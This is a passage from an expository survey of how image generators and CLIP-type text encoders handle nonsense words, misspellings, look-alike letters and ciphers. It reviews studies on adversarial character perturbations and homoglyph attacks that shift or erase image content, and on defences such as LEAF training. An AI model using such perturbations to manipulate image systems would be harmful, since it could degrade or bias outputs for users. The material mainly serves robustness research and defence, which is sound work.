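where $\hat w$ is that direction and $\hat v$ is the word's vector, both scaled to length one. For CLIP, $\hat v$ came from the text encoder. For Stable Diffusion, it came from the average of several pictures that the model drew for the word. A higher score means that the word or its pictures lie closer to the sharp end.

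A random "sharp" word scored higher than a random "round" word 77% of the time with CLIP and 74% of the time with Stable Diffusion (chance is 50%). People had more difficulty seeing the difference. They matched two pictures to "kiki" and "bouba" correctly 73% of the time, but for pairs of other invented words they were right only 55% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

Neither model receives audio, so any effect must come from spelling. Alper and Averbuch-Elor suggest that the models learned correlations between letters and shapes from their training data. They also found that invented words resembling real ones could produce pictures of the objects those real words name.

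In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) found no consistent effect in a stricter test. They showed pairs of abstract shapes, one with a curved outline and one with a jagged outline, to two versions of CLIP. A model succeeded only if it chose a fitting word for both shapes in a pair. The models succeeded about 80% of the time with real adjectives, but neither was consistently better than chance with invented words.

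They suspect that the earlier method detected relations between word forms and the chosen adjectives rather than a link between sounds and shapes. "Plump" and "chubby", for example, contain several of the letters used in the "round" words. They also cite Iida and Funakura, who tried to repeat the experiment with Japanese models and did not find the expected effect, although Japanese speakers show a particularly strong one.

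Both results can be right, because spelling may shift the average over hundreds of words without determining the outcome for any single pair. Classifier-free guidance could then make a weak tendency visible in generated pictures even when CLIP's own choices are unreliable. Sound clusters may therefore have some influence, but there is little reason to prefer Fraser's theory to the simpler explanation that the model responds to familiar fragments.

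### Blending similar-sounding words

If a nonsense word resembles two real words, the model could draw one or combine both. Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues studied this with Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation* (2024). They wanted to build a system that draws what people might imagine on hearing an invented word, for use in areas such as brand naming.

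They first tested the image network without nonsense words. For each of 1,000 pairs of nouns, they mixed the two text vectors in different proportions and generated ten pictures from each mixture. They then used a CLIP-based detector to check which of the two things each picture showed. Blending was most common with an even mixture, but the rate depended on how many of the ten pictures had to show blending for the mixture to count.

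| Result for even mixtures | At least 1 of 10 | At least 2 of 10 | At least 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both things in the same picture | 82% | 62% | 30% |
| Each thing in enough pictures, together or separately | 93% | 86% | 47% |

Some pictures showed two distinct things, such as a calf in a cave, and others fused them, as with "armour" and "spider". When one noun made up 90% of the mixture, the other appeared in at least two pictures for only 15% to 27% of pairs. The network therefore produces both things fairly often when the vectors are balanced, but mostly produces only one when they are not.

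To handle nonsense words, Matsuhira and colleagues replaced CLIP's text encoder with one they had trained on pronunciation. The new encoder places an invented word near real words that sound similar, such as "broin" near "brain" and "bone", and "blour" near "flower" and "flour". It produces only a pooled embedding, but Stable Diffusion needs 77 vectors. The system therefore finds the nearest known words, works out which mixture of their pooled embeddings best reproduces the new one, and mixes their full sets of vectors in the same proportions.

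The experiment used 242 invented English words. With the setting that converted the vectors most accurately, the subject of the nearest real word appeared in at least two of ten pictures for 94% of the invented words, and the subject of the second-nearest appeared in at least two for 81%. Both subjects appeared together in at least two pictures for 62%. A different setting raised this last figure to 71%, but its pictures were so abstract that the detector may have recognised things that weren't there.

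These rates are biased towards blending, because Matsuhira and colleagues had excluded 28 other words that lay too close to a single real word. They also had to balance the encoder's training data, because an earlier version always placed "calve", which they pronounced to rhyme with "have", close to "calf", which was more frequent than "cave" in the training captions. An encoder with ordinary training data may therefore place such a word close to the more common real word, leaving the image network nothing to blend.

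They suspect that the start and end markers largely decide which concepts appear. In CLIP, the end marker varies with the prompt but the start marker doesn't, which suggests that the end marker has this effect. The marker swaps by Yi and colleagues also suggest this.

None of this shows that the standard CLIP encoder would place "broin" between "brain" and "bone". In a classification task from *IPA-CLIP* (2023), an earlier project by the same group, the pronunciation-based model confused "block plane" with "buckle", which sounds similar, whereas CLIP confused "slug" with "snail", which has a similar meaning. Standard CLIP may still react to parts of an invented word, but through the word's tokens rather than its sound.

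### Recovering an intended meaning

A person who invents a word may have a particular picture in mind, as Kelly did with his monster. *Cross-Modal Associations in Creativity* (Illion, Wang and Gabora, 2026) measured how well others can tell which picture was meant. People, ChatGPT and Gemini invented words and made a picture for each one. The researchers removed pictures of recognisable objects and words that simply joined existing ones. A second group of people and the two chatbots then matched sets of ten words to ten pictures.

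Random guessing would get 10% of the matches right. People got about 20% right, ChatGPT about 40% and Gemini about 50%. An invented word therefore usually contains too little information for other people to identify the picture its inventor had in mind. The chatbots did better partly because chatbots had made some of the pairs. On pairs made by people, ChatGPT did about as well as people, and only Gemini did better.

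These scores provide little evidence about text encoders. A chatbot that can process images receives all ten pictures and can compare them before answering. A diffusion model receives only the vectors for one word and has to generate the picture itself, so an association strong enough to pick the best of ten pictures may be far too weak to make the model generate the intended one.

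## Experiments with typing errors and look-alike letters

A misspelled word, unlike a nonsense word, has an intended meaning. Someone who types "a rde ball" wants a red ball, so experimenters can measure how much of that meaning is missing from the image. The measured loss depends heavily on how they choose the errors.

### Typing errors, look-alikes and sound-alikes

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on Stable Diffusion with three kinds of error that people might make: typing errors, look-alike characters, and sound-alike spellings. The prompts came from four sources, including ChatGPT and collections of image captions, with 100 from each. For every prompt, a program searched for small errors that changed the pictures a lot.

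They measured the damage with the CLIP score, which is 100 times the cosine similarity between a picture's CLIP vector and that of the correctly spelled prompt. Three people also rated how well the pictures matched the prompt. The table shows averages over the four sources, using the search criterion that lowered the scores more.

| Kind of error | Example | Characters changed per prompt | CLIP score before | CLIP score after | Prompts with clearly worse pictures, according to people |
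|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | a rde ball | 2.6 | 27.3 | 21.8 | 81% |
| Look-alike | a rêd ball | 2.1 | 27.3 | 21.5 | 82% |
| Sound-alike | a read ball | 5.3 | 27.3 | 21.6 | 82% |

The final scores are similar partly because the program stopped once it had done enough damage. The number of changed characters is more informative. Two look-alike characters did about as much damage as five changes that preserved the sound. In a separate test on 50 image captions, where all three kinds of error affected the same share of words, look-alikes also lowered the score fastest and sound-alikes slowest.

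Gao and colleagues suggest that look-alikes completely disrupt the original word's embedding. This fits how CLIP's tokenizer works, since an accented letter or a digit inside a word breaks up its usual token. Some of the sound-alike changes, by contrast, left the tokens unchanged. One turns "sky" into "SKY", which the tokenizer converts back to lower case. Such changes may account for part of the higher count.

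Gao and colleagues also found altered prompts whose pooled embedding stayed fairly close to the original's while the pictures changed. They argue from this that the errors in the prompts don't act on the text encoder alone. But the altered text can reach the image network only through the encoder. A more likely explanation is that the pooled embedding misses changes in the per-token vectors, which Stable Diffusion uses instead.

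### Random errors and worst-case errors

When Gao and colleagues altered important words by hand, many of the prompts still produced correct pictures. A search program finds the errors that do the most damage, while a person's typing errors are more or less random. If $D(x')$ is the damage that an altered prompt $x'$ does to the picture, a study of random errors estimates the average of $D$ over all small errors, and a worst-case study estimates its maximum.

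In *ProTIP*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2024) randomly inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced letters in 10% of a prompt's words, then tested whether the new pictures matched the original prompt significantly worse than the original pictures did. For one prompt in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 347 of 400 random errors (87%) made no significant difference.

Other prompts were less robust. Across 36 prompts, an average of about 266 errors per prompt made no significant difference and about 103 did, excluding cases decided only at the last stage of the test. These figures somewhat overstate robustness to typing errors, because Zhang and colleagues counted only errors that left the prompt's CLIP text embedding similar to the original. They wanted to exclude changes of meaning, such as "a red ball" becoming "a red bell", but the rule may also have excluded typing errors that confuse the encoder.

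The two kinds of study can give very different impressions of the same model. For the prompt that withstood 87% of random errors, the chance that at least one of 20 random errors would do significant damage is

$$1-\left(\frac{347}{400}\right)^{20}\approx 0.94$$

A user who makes one typing error in this prompt will probably not notice any effect, but someone who tries 20 errors and keeps the worst will almost always find one that spoils the picture. Worst-case results are therefore useful for judging whether a system can withstand deliberate manipulation, but they overstate the harm from ordinary typing errors.

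In *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding-Level Augmentation*, Martirosyan and Karmanov (2025) removed letters from "An image of dog in black" to get "An image of dg in blak", and Stable Diffusion 3 drew a person. This shows that a model with T5 can also fail on a misspelling that people read easily, but a single example doesn't show how common such failures are.

Everyday errors also look fairly mild in Tran and Rossetto's *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025), which tested CLIP models in video search. The study ran 190 queries on about a million still frames and compared the rankings before and after a change to the query. Typing errors, capital letters and punctuation disturbed the rankings less than synonyms and paraphrases did, even though synonyms and paraphrases kept the meaning. Still, adding a full stop could change the results. The study didn't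 involve image generation, but it suggests that a user's choice of words may matter more than an occasional typing error.

### One letter from another script

Replacing a single letter with a look-alike can change the style or setting of an image. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced single Latin letters with look-alikes (homoglyphs) from other scripts, often in words that hardly matter to the content. Given the unaltered prompt "A city in bright sunshine", DALL-E 2 drew cities in various styles. When the "A" was replaced with a Greek capital alpha, it drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. With the Scandinavian letter "Å", it drew cities by the water.

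The same thing happened with other subjects. For "A photo of a flag", DALL-E 2 tended to draw the flag of the United States, but a Greek "A" led to Greek flags and a Cyrillic "A" led to a range of European flags. In pictures of people, replacing a single letter could change faces, clothing and jewellery, often in a stereotyped way.

Struppek and colleagues measured the shift with 30 prompts about people, buildings and other cultural subjects such as food. Each prompt had a gap where an adjective could go, as in "A small # town". They generated pictures with the gap removed and pictures with a homoglyph in its place, then compared both sets with a description that named the culture, here "A small Greek town". The measure is

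$$\text{Relative Bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S(\tilde x_i,z_i)-S(x_i,z_i)}{S(x_i,z_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is a picture from the plain prompt, $\tilde x_i$ a picture from the prompt with the homoglyph, $z_i$ the description that names the culture, and $S$ the cosine similarity between a picture and a text. If the similarity to "A small Greek town" rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the Relative Bias is 25%. To calculate $S$, they used an OpenCLIP model trained on different data from the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion, so that the two would be less likely to share the same associations.

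In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the strength of the effect depended on the script and the subject. The Greek letter mainly affected images of buildings. The Korean letter and one used in African languages strongly affected images of people, and the Arabic letter affected all three groups of prompts. The Cyrillic letter had a smaller but noticeable effect.

Results for DALL-E 2 were broadly similar but varied more. Its interface didn't let the experimenters fix the starting noise, so some of the differences between pictures weren't caused by the letter. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different CLIP-type encoder, most effects were smaller, and those of the Cyrillic and African letters almost disappeared. The effect of the Korean letter seemed stronger.

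In these measurements, the homoglyph was an extra, separate character, not a replacement for a letter inside a word, so the comparison doesn't show how strong the effect is when the homoglyph is part of a word such as "of" or "city". The DALL-E 2 examples show that the effect can also occur inside words. It tends to weaken in long, detailed prompts, and explicit attributes such as "blonde" can interfere with it.

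A homoglyph in an important word can also remove the thing the word names from the image. When Struppek and colleagues replaced the first letter of "Ben" in "Big Ben in the rain" with its Cyrillic look-alike, DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without the clock tower.

### Character codes and learned associations

People treat the Latin "A" and the Greek "Α" as the same because they look the same. The text encoder receives only tokens derived from their character codes, which contain nothing about a letter's shape, so it has to learn from captions what each character goes with. Greek letters presumably appear more often in captions for pictures of Greece than for pictures of other places, so the encoder can associate a single Greek letter with the country, just as it can respond to longer familiar fragments.

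Several results indicate that the association is in the text encoder. Struppek and colleagues computed CLIP vectors for individual characters and found that characters from the same script clustered together. They then subtracted the vector for the Latin "o" from that of a non-Latin character and added the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt. Stable Diffusion's images shifted towards the culture associated with the character's script, even though the prompt contained no non-Latin characters.

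They also tested statistically whether characters lie close to words for the matching culture. The Greek test measured whether Greek letters are closer than Latin letters to words such as "Athens" and "Crete", relative to words such as "Berlin" and "Washington". The effect was significant for all five scripts and ranged from 1.07 standard deviations for the African characters to 1.86 for the Cyrillic ones. A multilingual version of CLIP, trained on about a hundred languages, showed no significant effect for any of them.

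One possible reason is that a multilingual encoder is trained on captions about many subjects in each script, so a Greek letter is only weak evidence that the picture shows Greece. However, Struppek and colleagues tested only the multilingual encoder's vectors and did not generate pictures with it.

### Repairing the encoder for known homoglyphs

Changing the encoder alone provides stronger evidence about the cause. Struppek and colleagues made two copies of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, kept one ($E$) fixed and trained the other ($E'$) to reduce

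$$L=-\underset{z}{\text{mean}}\;S\big(E(z),E'(z)\big)-\sum_{h}\underset{z}{\text{mean}}\;S\big(E(z),E'(z\oplus h)\big)$$

where $S$ is again cosine similarity and $z\oplus h$ is the prompt $z$ with one Latin "o" replaced by the homoglyph $h$. The left-hand term keeps the vectors of ordinary prompts close to what they were. The right-hand term pulls the vector of a prompt with a homoglyph towards that of the same prompt in Latin letters.

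After 500 training steps with five look-alikes of "o", the cultural shift in Stable Diffusion 1.5 had almost disappeared, though some characters still had small effects. The image network was unchanged, so the encoder must have caused most of the shift. Picture quality hardly changed, with the FID (lower is better) going from 17.05 to 17.22.

A simpler remedy would be to replace look-alikes with Latin letters, or reject non-Latin text, before the prompt reaches the encoder. But this would also affect users who want to write a name or place in its own script. Struppek and colleagues also note that the models tend to draw Western subjects by default, so some users may welcome a way to shift the pictures towards their own culture. The trained encoder still accepts other scripts, although it learned to treat only the five chosen characters as Latin letters.

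### LEAF: training against any small change

A list of homoglyphs can't cover ordinary misspellings, because almost any letter can change into any other. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, therefore trained CLIP text encoders on small changes of every kind. Their method, LEAF, counts changes with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Its aim is

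$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{S'_i:\,d(S_i,S'_i)\le k}\;\lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(S_i)-f_\theta(S'_i)\rVert^2$$

Here $S_i$ is a caption and $S'_i$ is the same caption with at most $k$ characters changed. The original encoder $f_{\text{CLIP}}$ stays fixed. For each caption, training searches for a change that moves the embedding far from the original, then adjusts the new encoder $f_\theta$ to reduce that distance. Because the target is the old embedding of the correct caption, people can use the new encoder in an existing image model without retraining the rest.

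Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained on 80,000 captions, changing one character at a time. They excluded changes that created new English words, a rule from earlier work on image generation. Without this rule, a one-character change could turn "bear" into "beer", "stop" into "shop" or "bananas" into "bandanas", and an image of a shop sign would correctly match the changed prompt. The sound-alike "a read ball" from Gao and colleagues would break the rule, so some of the damage in that earlier study may come from prompts whose meaning had changed.

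In one test, CLIP sorted news articles into four categories, such as sports and business, without training for the task. It chose the category whose example picture best matched the text. Each article was then altered with the most harmful single-character change that a strong search could find. On these altered articles, LEAF raised accuracy from 44.5% to 63.3% in a model whose image encoder had already been trained to withstand altered pictures. With OpenAI's original image encoder, LEAF raised it from 44.7% to 60.1%, while accuracy on unaltered articles slipped from 74.4% to 73.9%.

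The choice of training errors made a large difference here too. Training on random changes raised accuracy under worst-case errors by 9.9 percentage points, while training on changes selected for their harm raised it by 18.7. Most random errors are mild, so an encoder can learn to handle them and still be vulnerable to the rare ones that do the most damage.

With four or more changed characters, the accuracy of CLIP without LEAF was close to zero. Random guessing among four categories would give 25%, so the errors had pushed the article's embedding towards a wrong category rather than just erasing its meaning.

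An alternative is to correct spelling before the prompt reaches the encoder. Zhang and colleagues tried three correction programs, and all of them made Stable Diffusion more robust to random errors. However, Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that earlier work on text classifiers easily defeated such programs with deliberately chosen errors.

### Pictures from the repaired encoders

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also put their encoders into Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. For each encoder, they chose the character changes that moved the embedding furthest, again without creating new English words. The table shows the CLIP scores of the resulting pictures against the original MS-COCO captions.

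| Characters changed | Stable Diffusion 1.5, original encoder | Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LEAF | SDXL, original encoders | SDXL with LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 27.5 | 28.0 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 22.6 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

With LEAF, it took about one more changed character to cause the same loss. In SDXL, three changes with the new encoders did as much damage as two with the old ones. The benefit for a single change was small. On Flickr30k, a second collection of captions, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored slightly lower with LEAF after one change (30.4 compared with 30.7) but higher after two.

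The small benefit is surprising because LEAF repaired the embedding much better than the picture. After one change to MS-COCO captions, the cosine similarity between the original and altered embeddings was 0.56 with the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.87 with LEAF. One likely reason is that LEAF trains the single vector that summarises a caption, whereas the image network receives a vector for every token. Training may improve the end marker, on which the picture depends heavily, without fully restoring the vectors of the misspelled word. Training on all the per-token vectors would test this explanation.

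In one failure, "grizzly" was misspelled as "griezly" in a caption about "a big burly grizzly bear", and the word "grass" was also changed. Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced a picture involving a footballer, although the word "bear" was intact. This is probably because "Griez" also begins the surname of the French footballer Antoine Griezmann. The misspelling seems to have introduced a strong association of its own as well as weakening the link to bears.

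The steady decline with each changed character is also relevant to ciphers. ROT13 changes all eight letters of "a red cube", twice as many as the largest change in the table. The comparison is rough because the table's errors were chosen for their effect, unlike ROT13's. But LEAF's training would not teach an encoder to reverse a cipher, because it teaches the encoder to give a slightly altered caption the embedding of the original, which requires most of the caption to be intact.

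Ignoring misspellings can also be a disadvantage, for example when someone wants a picture of a sign with a deliberate spelling mistake. Image models already do this poorly. *Imag-Eval* (2026) tested models on text with specified typing errors, and in 30% of the failures the picture contained a different misspelling. An encoder that maps "cueb" to nearly the same embedding as "cube" would presumably make such requests even harder to fulfil, though the LEAF experiments did not test this.

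### Reconstructing a sentence from its embedding

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried to recover captions from their embeddings alone. They computed one embedding for each of 100 MS-COCO captions. For each caption, a program started from random tokens and adjusted them to bring their embedding as close as possible to the caption's.

| Encoder | Words recovered, original | Words recovered, with LEAF |
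|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.4% | 46.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 33.5% | 49.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 43.7% | 54.8% |

These figures count a word as recovered if it appears anywhere in the reconstruction. For a caption about an ugly hotel bathroom, the reconstruction from the original ViT-H/14 contained "ugly" and "bathroom" but not "hotel". The LEAF version's reconstruction contained all three. Word order was poor with every encoder, which fits the evidence that CLIP's summary vector loses many relations between words.

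The program may have recovered more words with LEAF because the new embeddings were easier to search, not because they contained more information. For ViT-L/14, it also found closer matches, with the average similarity between the reconstruction's embedding and the target rising from 0.89 to 0.95. Since the search can miss words that are there, the percentages are a lower limit on what each vector contains.

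The reconstructions often mixed real words with stray symbols and fragments, yet their CLIP embeddings were close to those of ordinary captions. This is consistent with Bach's explanation of the gibberish that made DALL-E 2 draw birds.

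## Comparisons of text encoders and tests of language models on coded text

LEAF made CLIP less sensitive to misspellings without making it larger. The language models that have mostly replaced CLIP in newer image models are far larger and were trained on much more text, including some in ROT13. They can often decode a message when a user asks them to, but as text encoders they only produce vectors, and larger encoders don't always produce better ones.

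### Which layers of a language model to use

Published image models differ in too many other ways for a comparison of them to show what their text encoders contribute. For *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), Wang, Ge and colleagues trained 27 versions of a Stable Diffusion U-Net on the same 46 million captioned pictures, changing only the encoder or the way they took vectors from it. They used GPT-4o to score, from 0 to 1, how well the generated pictures matched 1,600 prompts.

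Most image models use the vectors from the encoder's last layer. With these, T5-XXL scored 0.741, four ordinary language models up to twice its size scored 0.675 to 0.710, and a CLIP encoder scored 0.622. The language models did worst relative to T5 on prompts that involved a comparison, such as one in which only the largest tomato should be red.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how language models learn. A model such as Mistral-7B learns to predict the next token, so its last layers specialise in that prediction, and the middle layers may represent the meaning of the text better. The researchers tried single layers and then averages over all layers. The best method first normalises each layer's vectors:

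$$c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{LayerNorm}(h_i)$$

where $h_i$ are the vectors from layer $i$ and $N$ is the number of layers. Normalising puts all layers on the same scale, so that layers with large values don't dominate the average.

| Vectors taken from | Mistral-7B | T5-XXL |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.675 | 0.741 |
| Layer 15 | 0.725 | not tested |
| Plain average of all layers | 0.731 | not tested |
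| Average of normalised layers | 0.769 | 0.747 |

The same language model was therefore clearly worse or clearly better than T5, depending on which layers supplied the vectors. T5 hardly gained from averaging, probably because its encoder doesn't have to predict the next token.

Mistral's first layer scored only 0.375. At that depth, the vectors contain little or no context, and the model has hardly begun to join word pieces. The U-Net was trained on these vectors, so unfamiliarity can't explain the low score. The result supports the view that U-Nets depend on the encoder to process language, although the vectors may also have lacked information about word order, which no image network could restore.

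Larger models scored higher in the two families that Wang and colleagues tested at the last layer. The score rose from 0.640 with the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to 0.710 with the 9-billion version, and from 0.655 with the 1.5-billion version of Qwen2 to 0.683 with the 7-billion version. Both increases are smaller than the 0.094 that Mistral gained from normalised averaging. The guidance scale also affected the scores considerably, possibly more than the choice of encoder, so they fixed it at 7.0.

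### Why the rankings disagree

Three other controlled studies arrived at different rankings.

*DiT-Air* (Chen, Qian and colleagues at Apple, 2025) compared three text encoders in a diffusion transformer trained on 1.5 billion captioned pictures. Apple's own CLIP model, in which each position can reflect the whole text, came first on most measures. A language model came first on GenEval, scoring 72.6 compared with 70.4 for CLIP and 65.3 for T5-XXL. T5 had the lowest error on the training objective but the worst benchmark scores, so a model that predicts noise better does not necessarily follow prompts better.

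*GRAN-TED* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests text encoders without images, using 6,641 captions, each paired with one true statement and several false ones that change a detail such as a colour or a relation. A small trained network condenses the encoder's vectors for each text into a single vector. The encoder passes an item if the true statement's vector is the closest to the caption's. Guessing would score about 25%. UMT5-XXL, a multilingual relative of T5, scored 44.6% with its last layer, compared with 53.6% for the language model Qwen3-8B and 55.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, which also processes images.

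Across eight encoders, the test's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with scores for how well generated pictures matched their prompts. UMT5-XXL scored far below the others, which could have inflated this figure, but the correlation calculated from the published scores is still 0.96 without it.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, found the opposite ranking. In their diffusion transformer, T5Gemma, a newer model family that has an encoder and a decoder like T5, did better than Qwen3, Qwen3-VL and a recent CLIP-type model. On DPG-Bench, which tests models on long, detailed prompts, T5Gemma-2B scored 84.7 and Qwen3-VL-2B scored 82.3.

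| Study | Image network | Layers taken from the language models | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | U-Net | Last, or all | T5 ahead with the last layer, Mistral ahead with all layers, CLIP well behind T5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Diffusion transformer | One middle and one deeper layer | CLIP ahead on most measures, T5 behind |
| Li and colleagues | Diffusion transformer | Last, or all | Language models ahead of UMT5 either way |
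| Zeng and colleagues | Diffusion transformer | Last | T5Gemma ahead of Qwen3, Qwen3-VL and CLIP |

The choice of layers explains part of the disagreement. Zeng and colleagues used the last layer, and Wang and colleagues also found language models at a disadvantage when they used that layer. Zeng and colleagues might have got a different ranking if they had averaged over all layers.

It can't explain the result for UMT5, which lost to language models even at the last layer. Despite their similar names, T5-XXL, UMT5-XXL and T5Gemma are separate models with different training. The CLIP models also differ, since Wang and colleagues used a public one limited to 77 tokens, while Apple's researchers trained their own.

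One of the scores on which Apple's CLIP encoder came first is calculated with a CLIP model, which may favour pictures made from CLIP vectors. Such a bias can't fully explain the encoder's lead, because it also came first on T2I-CompBench, a test of how models combine objects and attributes.

The adapter, the small network that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the image network can use, also affects the results. When Zeng and colleagues replaced a simple adapter of 2.6 million parameters with a transformer block of 17.2 million, the DPG-Bench score rose from 84.7 to 86.3, and the score for drawing long texts nearly doubled, from 0.21 to 0.41. Adding the same block on the image side helped much less, so most of the gain came from converting the text vectors better.

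Zeng and colleagues also supplied T5Gemma's vectors twice, as if they came from two encoders. The text-drawing score rose to 0.31 when each copy had its own adapter, but stayed at 0.23 when the copies shared one. Part of the advantage of models that combine several encoders may therefore come from the extra adapters. But the encoders ranked in largely the same order with a bigger adapter, so weak adapters don't explain why Qwen3 did worse.

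These studies don't support a general rule that larger encoders condition images better. T5Gemma-9B was not consistently better than T5Gemma-2B. In Li and colleagues' test, the 4-billion, 8-billion and 32-billion versions of Qwen3 all scored between 53% and 54% when the vectors came from the last layer. With normalised averaging across all layers, they scored 55.3%, 55.8% and 57.0%, so the extra size helped only with averaging.

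All four studies also used ordinary prompts, so an encoder's advantage on prompts about the number of objects or the relations between them is weak evidence about how it represents the misspelling "cueb" or a line of Base64.

### Encoders that receive every letter

A larger encoder with an ordinary tokenizer still receives token numbers instead of letters. ByT5, a variant of T5, processes text one byte at a time, so each letter of an English word has its own position. In *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022), Liu, Garrette and colleagues compared the two encoders by training image models on the same data for the same number of steps, some with T5 and some with ByT5. They had each model draw given words in 2,000 pictures. A text-recognition program then checked the spelling, counting a word as correct only if every letter was right.

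ByT5 raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for the most frequent words and more than 30 for the least frequent. The advantage persisted with a ByT5 encoder 43% smaller than T5-XXL. The true difference may be larger, because the recognition program marked some correct spellings as errors. In a hand-checked sample, 34% of the errors it reported for ByT5 were correct spellings, compared with 9% for T5.

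A model with ordinary tokens can still learn spelling, but it has to infer from examples which letters each token stands for. It sees fewer examples of rare words, which is consistent with the larger gap for those words. Large language models have learned a good deal about spelling. In the shift-cipher study described below, GPT-4 and two similar models rarely made mistakes when copying the letters of a coded word.

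Byte-level input should also make misspellings easier to recognise. ByT5 receives "cube" and "cueb" as the same four bytes with the last two swapped, whereas an ordinary tokenizer may produce entirely different tokens. Replacing the "e" in "red" with a Cyrillic "е" would change one byte into two and leave the others unchanged. Base64 text would keep its capitals, and the tokenizer would not split it in irregular places.

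ByT5 makes a prompt's letters available, but the encoder would still have to learn what misspelled or encoded strings mean, including the rule for reversing a cipher. Liu and colleagues measured how well image models draw correctly spelled words in images, so their results don't show whether ByT5 would help a model draw a cube from the prompt "a red cueb".

### Shift ciphers

In cipher tests, a language model usually has to write out the decoded text, which makes its success easy to measure. The simplest case is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, as ROT13 does.

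*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could decode seven-letter words in which every letter had been shifted the same number of places along the alphabet. It covered all 25 possible shifts, and the prompt named the shift and gave an example. When GPT-4 had to answer directly, it got every word wrong for most of the shifts. When the prompt showed it how to decode one letter per line, its average accuracy rose to 32%.

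It did almost perfectly on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters. GPT-4 could therefore do the reasoning the task required, but it applied the procedure to letters unreliably. Its errors followed the number of places it had to count. For a shift of $n$, that number is

$$\min(n,\,26-n)$$

because a shift of 25 can be undone by moving one place forward. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered at the largest shifts.

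A shift of 13 was an exception: GPT-4's accuracy had a clear peak there, even though that shift needs the most counting. Known as ROT13, it is by far the most common shift on the web, where people use it to hide puzzle answers and plot details, so GPT-4 had probably memorised some ROT13 text.

Accuracy also depended on whether the hidden word was common, such as "mariner", or nonsense, such as "xcbrouw". The table shows how many of 100 words GPT-4 decoded correctly when it wrote out the steps.

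| Hidden word | ROT13 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Common word | 70 | 53 |
| Nonsense string | 26 | 8 |

The written steps were often wrong even when the answer was right. GPT-4 recovered 70 common words from ROT13, but in 55 of those cases its written decoding had at least one wrong letter. It may have chosen a common word close to the letters it had written, or it may have memorized which word goes with the ROT13 string. Either would explain why it recovered fewer words with a shift of 4 and far fewer nonsense strings.

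The same tendency can produce convincing mistakes. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), an earlier study by McCoy and others, GPT-4 sometimes turned coded sentences into familiar sayings such as "We are what we repeatedly do." When the cipher shifted each letter by two places, GPT-4 wrote sentences about decryption and code breakers, apparently because the instructions had mentioned a cipher. A fluent English answer is therefore not evidence that a model decoded the text.

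Models trained to reason at length did better but showed the same pattern. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. For likely messages, it did about as well with a shift of 12 as with ROT13, but for less likely ones it did better with ROT13. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning for the shift of 12, which is rarer than ROT13.

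Image prompts mostly consist of common words in a predictable order, so a language model's bias toward likely answers would usually help it decode them.

### Other ciphers and scrambled text

ROT13 is a favourable case. In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested 18 language models on nine ciphers, using 262 passages averaging 134 characters. The models had to work out the rule from three examples of coded and plain text. An answer counted only if every character was right. The table gives the accuracy of four models in percent.

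| Cipher | What it does | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROT13 | Shifts letters by 13 | 38 | 83 | 73 | 60 |
| Atbash | Reverses the alphabet, so A becomes Z | 3 | 75 | 59 | 79 |
| Polybius | Replaces letters with grid coordinates | 0.4 | 73 | 44 | 79 |
| Vigenère | Varies the shift according to a keyword | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 | 7 |
| Reverse | Writes the text backwards | 25 | 64 | 11 | 15 |
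| SwapPairs | Exchanges neighbouring characters | 2 | 7 | 0.4 | 32 |
| WordShift | Moves the first three letters of each word to its end | 8 | 39 | 8 | 30 |

The effect of familiarity is clearest in GPT-4o, whose accuracy was 38% on ROT13 but 3% on Atbash. Atbash is no harder in principle, since both ciphers replace each letter with a fixed partner. However, o1 did better on Atbash and Polybius than on ROT13, so the effect isn't universal.

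Models often failed on the scrambled text in the last three rows, even though it keeps all the original characters. This doesn't mean that they can't read typing errors, which usually change much less of the text. SwapPairs swaps the characters in every pair, including spaces, so "Peter was born" becomes "ePet raw sobnr". Someone who types "cueb" for "cube" swaps only two letters and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged.

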